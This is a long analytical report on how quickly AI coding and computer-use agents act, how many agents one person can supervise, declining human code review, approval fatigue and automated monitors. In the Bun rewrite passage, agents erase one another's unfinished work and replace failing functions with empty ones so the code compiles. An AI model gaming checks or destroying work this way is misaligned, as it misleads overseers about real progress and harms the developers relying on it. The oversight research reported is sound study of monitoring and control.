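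A wait for approval can be much longer than that. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) notes that people may take minutes or hours to respond, and uses 30 minutes as a reference for planning. In TraceLab, at least nine in ten of the timed calls did not wait for approval, so any check came while they were running or afterwards. The developer had time to find and reverse a bad edit, but no chance to refuse a command before it ran.

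### How far these figures generalise

Zhu and colleagues warn that their logs come from their own group's use and may not represent other organisations or kinds of work. The logs also end in June 2026, so they include none of the GPT-6 models. Several larger or newer collections provide a partial check.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from 3.2 million users in June 2026. Arya and colleagues include a separate Microsoft coding agent. *TraceDance* (2026) gives averages for sessions of Claude Code and of OpenClaw, another agent. *RECEIPT* covers one team over three months.

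| Source | Sessions | Mean calls per session | Median calls per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 | 101 tool calls | 25 |
| Arya and colleagues, coding agent | 8,157 | About 116 tool calls | 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | 13 million | About 58 model calls | – |
| *TraceDance*, Claude Code | – | 52 tool calls | – |
| *RECEIPT* | 107 | About 855 tool calls | – |

Session length varies widely. The six developers in *RECEIPT* averaged eight times as many calls per session as the 43 in TraceLab, though *RECEIPT* left out scripted sessions, which are probably short, and counted sub-agents' calls. Sessions are a poor unit for comparing developers, because one may keep a conversation going for weeks while another starts a new one for every question.

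The number of tool calls per instruction is more consistent across studies. In *TraceDance*, an average Claude Code session has 5.8 user messages and 52.4 tool calls, or about 9 calls per message. The figure in *TraceLab* is 10.8 tool calls per request.

The typical pace is similar too. In Arya and colleagues' coding agent, the median time from one tool call to the next was between 6 and 10 seconds, and the median step in TraceLab takes about 5 seconds. The median was therefore a few seconds both among a few dozen researchers and in a large company's product.

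The average of 2.5 calls a minute is less certain, because it depends on how often the agent runs something slow. The developers in TraceLab used their agents to build and test research systems, and a tenth of their tool calls with a measurable duration took longer than 13.6 seconds. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* cites another set of coding logs, in which only a tenth took longer than 2.03 seconds. Agents would act more often for developers whose tests finish quickly, perhaps closer to the rate of 5 calls a minute found when slow calls are left out.

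Models accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time in benchmark tests by Yuan and colleagues, compared with 41% in TraceLab. The model's speed therefore affects an agent's pace more on short, self-contained tasks than in daily work.

These comparisons mostly cover agents that a developer talks to. GitHub also sells a version of Copilot that works alone. According to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), a developer assigns it an issue, a written description of a bug or task. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and records its work as it goes. If the developer comments on the result, the agent starts another round. Because the developer reviews finished work, the speed of individual calls matters much less than how many finished changes arrive in a day.

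Agents sometimes start work without a person prompting them. In *TraceDance*, people wrote three quarters of the messages that started Claude Code working, but only 31% of those for OpenClaw. The harness generated the rest, including regular scheduled prompts. An agent prompted on a schedule can act when nobody is at the keyboard, so there may be no one paying attention during the pause before its next burst of calls.

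## How fast do browsing and computer-use agents act?

A computer-use agent works through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person, so it can operate programs that have no other interface. A browsing agent does the same inside a web browser. Both run the same loop as a coding agent, except that the harness sends the model a screenshot and the model replies with an action, such as a click at a particular point or a line of text to type. The harness then waits briefly for the program to respond before taking the next screenshot.

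*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that later speed studies use. It has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu computer, involving spreadsheets, email, image editing and other everyday software, and a script checks whether the agent completed each one.

### The slow agents of 2025

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 of these tasks. The study first appeared in 2025 and describes that year's agents. Doubling the line spacing of two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes, while the researchers estimate that a person with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds. Creating a user account with access to only one folder took Agent S2 50 steps and over 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long.

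Model calls took up nearly all of that time. Agent S2 called a large model to plan each step and again to reflect on the result, and these calls took 87% of its time. GTA1 requested several plans at once and had another model choose among them. Taking screenshots and moving the mouse accounted for about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's. Each call also included the history of the task so far, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

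The agents also took too many steps. Abhyankar and her colleagues worked out by hand the shortest sequence of steps for every OSWorld task and compared it with the published logs of 16 agents. Even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Some of the extra steps came from clicking in the wrong place, which could make GTA1 take up to 30 more steps on a single task.

Agent S2 spent at least 48 seconds on each step of the user-account task, which would have given a supervisor time to review each one. The slowest group in Hossain's experiment, which read a full log before each decision, took 39 seconds per decision.

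By early 2026 the same line of agents was faster. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reports that Agent S3, the successor to S2, averaged 313 seconds and about nine steps per OSWorld task, or 35 seconds a step. The paper's own agent, which searches through alternative courses of action before choosing one, completed 64% of tasks, compared with 54% for Agent S3, but averaged nearly 19 minutes per task.

### A minute and a half per task

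*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) tested 56 combinations of model, harness and settings on the same 50 OSWorld tasks and the same virtual machines. One of the models was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026 with an emphasis on computer use (Fortune, 2026). At low reasoning effort, which limits how much intermediate reasoning the model writes, Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per task and scored 90.8%, counting partial credit.

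Astra sent its actions in batches, and the harness ran the actions in each batch in order. An average task took 89.5 seconds and 5.9 batches, so a new batch started about every 15 seconds. The agent's side took 75.7 seconds of that time, mostly for model calls. Carrying out actions, letting programs respond and returning screenshots took 12.7 seconds, and pauses that the agent requested took 1.1 seconds.

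Fast agents save time mostly by writing fewer tokens, and their models don't necessarily generate tokens faster. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored about the same as Astra at its highest setting but took 444 seconds per task and wrote 10,435 tokens, compared with Astra's 1,579.

Agents still take many minutes to finish longer tasks. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of long tasks, Astra averaged 15 minutes per task at high effort and scored 75.0%. At its highest effort setting, it averaged nearly 21 minutes and scored 76.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort averaged 51 minutes and scored 60.2%.

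### Compared with people

Xie and colleagues also timed people on every OSWorld task. People took a median of 111.94 seconds per task and completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly. Astra's average time at low effort is a fifth shorter than the human median.

The people were computer science students with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks or the programs before. The estimate for the line-spacing edit suggests that someone who uses a spreadsheet every day would be faster. Under the same conditions, people needed a median of only 35.38 seconds per task on a sample of 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

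Other differences make the people look faster. The human figure is a median over all 369 tasks, while the agent figure is a mean over 50. Many of the human times were 900 seconds or more, so the students' mean was probably well above 112 seconds. Aggarwal and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on live websites. A good agent probably now finishes a short desktop task in about the same time as a competent newcomer to the software, and an expert may still be quicker.

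### When less thinking takes longer

Setting a model to reason less should speed it up, because it has fewer tokens to write. Aggarwal and colleagues found the opposite with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model:

| Reasoning effort | Time per task | Model calls | Tokens written | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 492 s | 56 | 1,598 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 268 s | 33 | 4,125 | 57.6% |
| High | 337 s | 38 | 5,167 | 59.6% |

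At low effort the model repeated actions that had already failed. In some tasks it kept trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it. Each call took between 8 and 9 seconds at all three settings, even though the model wrote more than four times as many tokens per call at medium effort as at low. Most of that time presumably went on things that don't depend on the length of the reply, such as processing the screenshot. The total time therefore depended mainly on the number of calls, and a little more reasoning greatly reduced that number.

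Lower reasoning effort can make an agent slower when the model makes mistakes that more reasoning would prevent. On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, taking 127 seconds at low and 250 at medium. Astra took about 90 seconds at either setting. On the harder tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Astra took longer at low effort (904 seconds) than at medium (828 seconds).

### When a faster screen takes longer

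The usual software for running these agents takes 2 to 3 seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, including a fixed 2-second pause. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version that took 2 to 28 milliseconds. Across five runs of 50 tasks at each speed, Astra's average time rose from 89.5 seconds with the usual software to 99.0 seconds with the faster version, and its score barely changed.

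The faster version cut the environment's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But it also removed the fixed pause that had given programs time to respond, so the screenshot often showed the screen before anything had changed. In one task, Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, but the screenshot it received didn't show the dialog. It requested another, which arrived 5.8 seconds later and showed the dialog.

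Astra's own work takes about 13 seconds per batch, so one extra look at the screen takes several times as long as the 2-second pause it replaces. With the faster screen, the average task grew from 5.9 batches to 8.2, and the pauses Astra requested grew from 1.1 seconds to 4.7. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a model could in theory request a pause of about 100 milliseconds and continue. Current models have not learned to do this because their training did not include screens this fast.

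Even a model that adapted perfectly would gain little, because removing the 12.7 seconds would still leave the average task at about 77 seconds. For now, most of the possible time savings are in the model calls.

### Batches of actions

An agent filling in a form can click a field, type a name and press Enter in a single batch. This takes only one model call, but the agent does not look at the screen between actions. A single action can also replace several smaller ones. In one spreadsheet task, tidying a column of film titles, Astra's five runs took between two and seven batches, and all earned full marks. The seven-batch run entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds. The two-batch run selected all 28 cells, filled them with one formula, saved the file and finished in 40 seconds.

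Aggarwal and colleagues also measured how much time Astra saves by batching actions. They ran it at its highest reasoning setting, rejected any request that contained more than one action, and blocked each next action until the agent had fetched a new screenshot. Its score stayed at 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 seconds to 183.

Dividing their averages gives the pace that someone watching the screen would see. Typing a whole string counts as one action, as does a pause that the agent requests.

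| Agent on OSWorld | Score | Time per task | One batch every | Actions per batch | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 90.8% | 90 s | 15 s | 3.3 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort, faster screen | 90.4% | 99 s | 12 s | 3.3 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 91.6% | 127 s | 18 s | 2.8 | 9 |
| The same, one action at a time | 91.6% | 183 s | 11 s | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 87.6% | 86 s | 6 s | 1.7 | 17 |
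| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 91.6% | 127 s | 8 s | 1.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 61.8% | 74 s | 7 s | 3.7 | 31 |

These rates are several times higher than the average of 2.5 calls a minute for coding agents in TraceLab. But a single on-screen action, such as opening a menu, usually does less than a coding agent's call, since one shell command can rename a thousand files.

The actions are also unevenly spaced. With Astra at low effort, the screen doesn't change for about 13 seconds while the model works. Then three actions run in about 2.2 seconds, including the pause at the end for the program to respond. Aggarwal and colleagues found that standard software takes between 0.15 and 0.2 seconds to deliver a click, so three clicks could take about half a second, far less than a driver needs to take over an automated car. If the first action in a batch selects the wrong file and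 the third deletes it, the person watching will see the mistake only after the deletion.

### Browser agents that consumers use

Researchers have timed consumer products less carefully. In *Building the Web for Agents*, Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025) timed Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, on 11 small tasks in three web applications in late 2025. It failed at one, and the other ten took between 4.4 and 229.5 seconds, with a median of about 22. Deleting a selected object took 16 seconds, and rotating a triangle by 90 degrees took 89 seconds. The results table gives total times but not the number of actions, so the action rate is unknown.

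The comparison comes from tests by Schultze and colleagues, who were promoting an alternative called VOIX. VOIX lets a website list the actions it offers in a form that a model can read, so the agent can call one directly without working out where to click. Deleting the object took 0.96 seconds with VOIX, and 10 of the 11 jobs took under 3 seconds.

If websites adopt something like this, the slow cycle of screenshots and clicks will disappear for many everyday tasks, and people will lose the time it gives them to see what an agent is about to do. A user watching Comet has up to 16 seconds to notice that it is about to delete the wrong object, but with a direct call the user would see nothing until the object was gone.

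### Acting in real time

Pausing to think also causes a problem when the screen keeps changing, because a button may move before the model's click arrives. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) proposes NightWatch, in which a small visual model checks every frame, faster than a person could, and can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel its actions.

Other researchers let the agent act between model calls. In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on browser games, some of which penalize inaction. A call to their main model, GPT-6.1 Sol, took a median of 6.1 seconds. With an ordinary harness that allows one action per call, the agent succeeded in 56.1% of attempts when the game paused for each call and in 38.3% when the game kept running.

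Their own harness lets the model write a short program that reads the screen and plays without further model calls. The program acts about every 0.4 seconds for up to two minutes and returns control to the model when it finishes or when the screen changes in a way that suggests its plan no longer fits. With this harness, the agent succeeded in 68.6% of attempts in real time, close to its 73.1% with the clock paused. One program won a shooting game after 103 actions of dodging and firing.

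At that pace the agent makes about 150 actions a minute. Someone who took 8 seconds to judge each action would have a supervision load of 20, so they could not check the actions live. They could read the program before it starts, but the one from the shooting game has about 20 lines, which would take six minutes to review at Kemerer and Paulk's rate for careful code review, and the program can run for at most two minutes. The model does not follow the game move by move either. If the program loses a life and the game restarts, the program keeps playing, and the model gets no information about this until it next regains control.

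Zhao and colleagues tested only games, where losing a spaceship does no real harm. But a program that clicks through a web page every 0.4 seconds would work the same way on an online shop or a company's accounts if someone connected it to one.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a model trained on screen recordings. It therefore works on video at 30 frames a second and predicts mouse movements and key presses directly, without writing out any reasoning first. The company reports a delay of 11 milliseconds between capturing the screen and acting, about a twentieth of the time a person needs to press a key when an expected light comes on.

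The evidence for FDM-1 is the company's own demonstrations and internal tests. In the demonstrations it shapes a gear in 3D-modelling software, looks for bugs in a mock banking app and steers a real car with the arrow keys. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the system in April but relied on the same demonstrations. Neither account shows how often it completes ordinary office tasks, which Astra's slower method does well.

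### Can a person follow one live?

Whether a person can keep up with an agent that works from screenshots depends on what they have to judge. With Astra at low effort, a person who takes 8 seconds to judge each batch of actions, as Yan's participants did, has a load of 0.52 and can keep up if attentive. At 16 seconds per batch, as in Hossain's experiment with short descriptions, the load is 1.07 and the person slowly falls behind. Judging each action separately gives a load of 1.7, even at 8 seconds per action.

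Claude Opus 5 finishes its tasks about as quickly as Astra but sends a batch every 6 seconds. If a person takes 8 seconds to judge each batch, the agent's load is 1.3. Task time is therefore a poor guide to how easy an agent is to watch. An agent that thinks for longer and then does more at once leaves a person longer gaps between batches.

These loads are based on checking times for people who were reading requests, and following a screen may be easier or harder. Many actions are as simple as a menu opening or a page scrolling, which most people recognise without deliberate effort. But the watcher has to find what changed, and a cursor that jumps from one place to another gives less warning than one moved by hand with a mouse. Seeing each action also doesn't guarantee spotting an error, as Grunde-McLaughlin's study showed.

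Watching also gets harder as tasks get longer. At high effort, Astra takes about 150 actions over 15 minutes to do a task from OSWorld 2.0, which is long enough for much of the vigilance decrement to set in. On the shorter OSWorld tasks, people may stop expecting errors because Astra earned full marks on 42 of the 50 in all five of its runs.

An attentive person can therefore follow one screenshot-driven agent live, understand what it is doing, and stop it between batches, but not partway through one. Nobody can follow the real-time systems action by action. If a task needs closer watching, the operator can make the agent take one action at a time. For Astra at its highest setting, this made tasks 44% longer and did not lower its score. It also gave the watcher 11 seconds per action, which is a load of 0.72 if each judgement takes 8 seconds.

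## How many agents can one person supervise at once?

An attentive person can follow one agent as it works on a screen. But developers can start several agents, leave them running and come back to each one when it finishes. Roboticists studied this arrangement in the early 2000s because they wanted one operator to control several robots. They worked out how many robots a person could keep busy, which is usually more than a person can watch.

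### The fan-out model

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below a chosen level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the performance back up. Together they give the fan-out:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

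Suppose a robot can search a building for 10 minutes before it needs new instructions, and the operator takes 2 minutes to give them. During those 10 minutes the operator can instruct five other robots, so the fan-out is 6. A seventh robot would add nothing, because one of the seven would always be waiting.

The model assumes that the robots are identical and independent and that the operator moves from one to the next without delay. Researchers can also measure fan-out by experiment, as Olsen and Wood describe in *Fan-out*. They found that beyond some point another robot adds little to a team's results.

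### Why the real number is lower

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested the model on simulated drones, which often had to wait for their operator. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of MIT course slides on the research, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) list three reasons for waiting. The operator may be working out what to do, may be busy with other drones, or may not yet have responded to a new situation.

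When Cummings and Mitchell included the time drones spend waiting for their operator, the predicted number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. The prediction still fell by 36% for a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions.

In the search example, if each robot waited an extra 3 minutes for attention, the fan-out would be 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1, or 3 instead of 6.

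Operators may also do worse if they try to supervise the maximum number of agents. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators supervising a group of robots together, and their results suggest operators may be more effective when they have some spare capacity. The queue calculation for the workload test also supports leaving spare capacity, because waits grow steeply as the load approaches 1.

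### Fan-out for coding agents

A coding agent's neglect time is roughly the length of a request, since the agent then stops and waits for the next message. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected for TraceLab, the median request lasts 38 seconds and the median gap before the next message is 84 seconds. If the gap stands for interaction time, the fan-out is 38 ÷ 84 + 1, or about 1.5. The fan-out is also about 1.5 using the mean request of 4.3 minutes and the mean gap of about 8.8 minutes, with gaps capped at an hour.

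Longer runs raise fan-out quickly. An agent that worked for 45 minutes between 84-second gaps would have a fan-out of about 33, though only about one request in a hundred in TraceLab lasts that long. If waiting reduced a developer's fan-out as much as it reduced the drone operators', the 33 would fall to between 11 and 21.

The gap probably overstates interaction time, because it also includes lunch, meetings and work on other sessions. Suppose a developer runs 12 agents, each of which works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The developer can keep only six busy, so every agent also waits 12 minutes for its turn. Each session's log then shows a 14-minute gap, and the formula gives a fan-out of 1.7 when the true figure is 6.

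For long runs, the error may go the other way. An agent working at the average pace makes about 112 calls in 45 minutes. A developer who spends 84 seconds on the result has three quarters of a second per call, so the fan-out of 33 holds only if they check almost nothing except the final answer.

### Agents kept busy and agents checked

The workload test gives a much smaller number. If each agent makes 2.5 calls a minute and each check takes 20 seconds, one agent produces a load of 0.83 and two produce 1.67. One person can therefore check at most 1.2 such agents live, no matter how long each agent runs.

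The limit rises a little if each agent stops after its run and waits while the developer checks everything it did. Checking 112 calls takes about 37.5 minutes, so the fan-out is 45 ÷ 37.5 + 1, or 2.2. A developer who kept 33 agents running could check only about one call in 28 at a load of 1.

Fan-out can be so much higher because, in the model, the operator can ignore a robot as long as it performs well enough. That is reasonable for a search robot, since the operator can usually see when it has stopped covering new ground. But a coding agent that has misunderstood its instructions can work for 45 minutes and look the same as one that understood them.

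Olsen and Wood recognised this problem and distinguished how long a robot can act effectively without a new command from how long an operator can trust it without supervision. TraceLab's run times measure how long coding agents keep going without a new command, but not how long a developer could safely leave one alone.

### How many agents people run

Developers' spending gives a rough idea of how much they use agents in everyday work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*) studied a mid-sized software company that pays for unlimited use of AI coding tools by its developers. In April 2026, the developers who submitted code used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code each. An average request in TraceLab would cost $1.01 at list prices, so $856 would pay for about 850 requests, or about 60 hours of running time.

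A working month has roughly 170 hours, so the average developer at this company probably had one agent running for about a third of the working day. The estimate is crude because it applies one group's costs to another group's spending, and an average doesn't show the heaviest users. Use is also growing fast, since the company's average spending was $42 nine months earlier.

More agents may be running than a developer started directly, because one agent can launch others. Claude Code has a tool for starting sub-agents and a feature called dynamic workflows, which runs a loop of tasks across many agents. A developer with a single conversation open may have dozens of agents running.

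### One engineer and 64 agents

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is a well-documented case of one person running many agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude Code to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. His post is therefore partly a company's account of its own product, although it lists the mistakes.

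Sumner ran about 50 workflows, at most four at a time. Each of those four had 16 agents, for a total of about 64 agents at the peak. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others checked it for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the first full translation in about two days.

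At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reviewing at Kemerer and Paulk's rate of 200 lines an hour would need six and a half hours to cover one minute's output. The whole change added more than a million lines, which would take over 5,000 hours to review, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

Sumner supervised the process instead of reviewing every line. He spent about three hours settling the translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the workflows' output, looked for problems and had Claude change the loop's instructions.

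About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the project began running commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he later told the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He gave the reviewing agents a new rule to reject workarounds, and the agents stopped doing this a few hours later.

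Before merging the new code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions. But he relied mostly on Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks and work whichever language Bun is written in. The new version passed them all.

It still broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line of code worked in the developers' test version but was missing from the released version, because Rust leaves that kind of statement out of release builds. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes.

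Sumner could run 64 agents because most of their work could be tested automatically. Few projects have both a finished program to copy and a million ready-made checks, so the rewrite is probably close to the best case for one person. Even then, he was supervising a handful of workflows, and other agents did most of the checking.

### Thirty thousand agents at one company

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to company figures reported in CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month.

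Dividing the decisions by the agents and the minutes in August gives about 0.75 decisions per agent per minute, less than a third of the average pace in TraceLab. Anthropic may count a decision differently from a tool call, and some agents may have spent much of their time waiting for long computations.

Even at that slower pace, checking every decision for 20 seconds would take about 7,500 people on duty at all times. Keeping the agents busy would take about 900 if each agent ran for 45 minutes between 84-second exchanges with a person.

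An automated monitor at Anthropic screens every action, and Mint reports that people see only about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week. These figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product. The 30,000 also can't be converted into agents per employee, because a single workflow like Sumner's can account for 16 of them.

### What happens to code review

When an agent finishes a change, the developer usually submits it as a pull request for a colleague to review, so more agents mean more work for reviewers even if each developer can handle their own agents. At Anthropic, human code review had become the bottleneck by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

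He et al. provide the most detailed evidence of how reviewers cope. They examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had more than tripled since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

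| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. An approval without a comment can mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong, or that they barely looked at it.

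Lack of time may be only part of the explanation. By April 2026, developers were submitting an average of 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing 44 pull requests of median size would take about 13.5 hours a month, up from less than 4 but still under a tenth of a working month. The true review time is higher, because a few very large pull requests raise the average size well above the median.

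The company's code did not get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures don't capture faults that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

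The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The study covers only that company, which was unusually keen on AI. Late in the study period, the company began approving some pull requests automatically, so part of the fall in human review was due to a deliberate policy.

Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more leniently than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Human review became rarer across the company as the volume of code grew, whether or not AI had written it.

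### Pull requests without a human reviewer

Open-source projects show a similar mixture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers AI projects from 224 organisations and counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author left a formal review. About 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use were reviewed, with little change from early 2024 onwards. The rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

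The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably cause it. The review rate is lowest, at under 30%, for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents. But only about half of that group's pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents can't be the whole reason for the low rate.

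*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a higher share of unreviewed code in its sample of open-source projects, where most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. About two thirds of them came from contributors who did not own any of the code they were changing. These contributors got approval faster and with less scrutiny than a project's core members, while outsiders who worked without AI waited longer than core members.

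Both studies count formal reviews. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without filing a review, so the unreviewed share can overstate the share that nobody read. It can also understate that share, because a formal review can consist of a single click.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites mixed evidence on how much people review AI-written code. One study found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen. Another analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He and colleagues, who compared changes by the same author, found no difference in the number of rounds.

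These findings can be consistent, because a study of review conversations includes only code that somebody reviewed. Reviewers may be spending more effort on the AI-written changes they look at while a growing number of changes get no human review.

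## How do people supervise agents in practice, and how many actions need a person?

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it run, and review the result. Setting limits and planning take none of the developer's time once the agent is running.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest public record of what people do while an agent runs. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so Claude did most of the sorting and labelling.

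### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, so a turn is nearly the same unit as a request. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, close to the 38 seconds in TraceLab, and the median barely changed over several months.

The length of the longest turns did change. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that the drop came from a rapid influx of new users and from people returning to narrower work tasks after the holidays. In TraceLab, one request in a hundred lasted 44 minutes or more, so those researchers left their agents alone for that long about ten times as often as Claude Code users in general.

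People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approval, in which Claude never asks permission. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt Claude because they approve each action, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong, which the company calls a form of active monitoring. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

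The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may be people changing a setting they disliked. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more input anyway. It also notes that software is unusually easy to test, so people in other fields may not shift in the same way.

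### Active monitoring or lapsed attention?

The same figures would appear if experienced users had mostly stopped watching and interrupted for other reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Users can notice a delay without following the work, so many interruptions are weak evidence of monitoring. If these shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

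Experienced users may also have interrupted more turns because each turn contained more actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a novice's prompt set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If the new users in the February study worked like these novices and the experienced users like these experts, new users interrupted once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. The comparison is rough, because one study measures practice with the tool and the other measures knowledge of the task. But it shows that interruptions per turn can nearly double without anyone watching more closely.

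Interruptions also depend on how often the agent goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People seem to pay more attention to whether the agent is doing the right job than to its individual commands. In the 400,000 sessions, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which include the commands to run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the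 agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, though fewer developers will have encountered that problem.

Both readings may be right. Developers may monitor the direction of the work but let their attention lapse over the commands, where irreversible damage can happen.

### What happens to approval prompts

Reid and colleagues call the habit of approving requests by reflex consent fatigue, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

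Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a much steeper drop than the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test.

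Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a filter in which a model checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The filter blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It missed 116, of which testers had refused 6. If every command that passed the filter had then gone to a person, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

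Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and the testers had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects. Their catch rate is also far below the 45% to 76% in Yan's and Hossain's experiments, but more than a third of the requests in those experiments were bad, compared with one per session in Anthropic's test. Bad requests are probably even rarer in real work.

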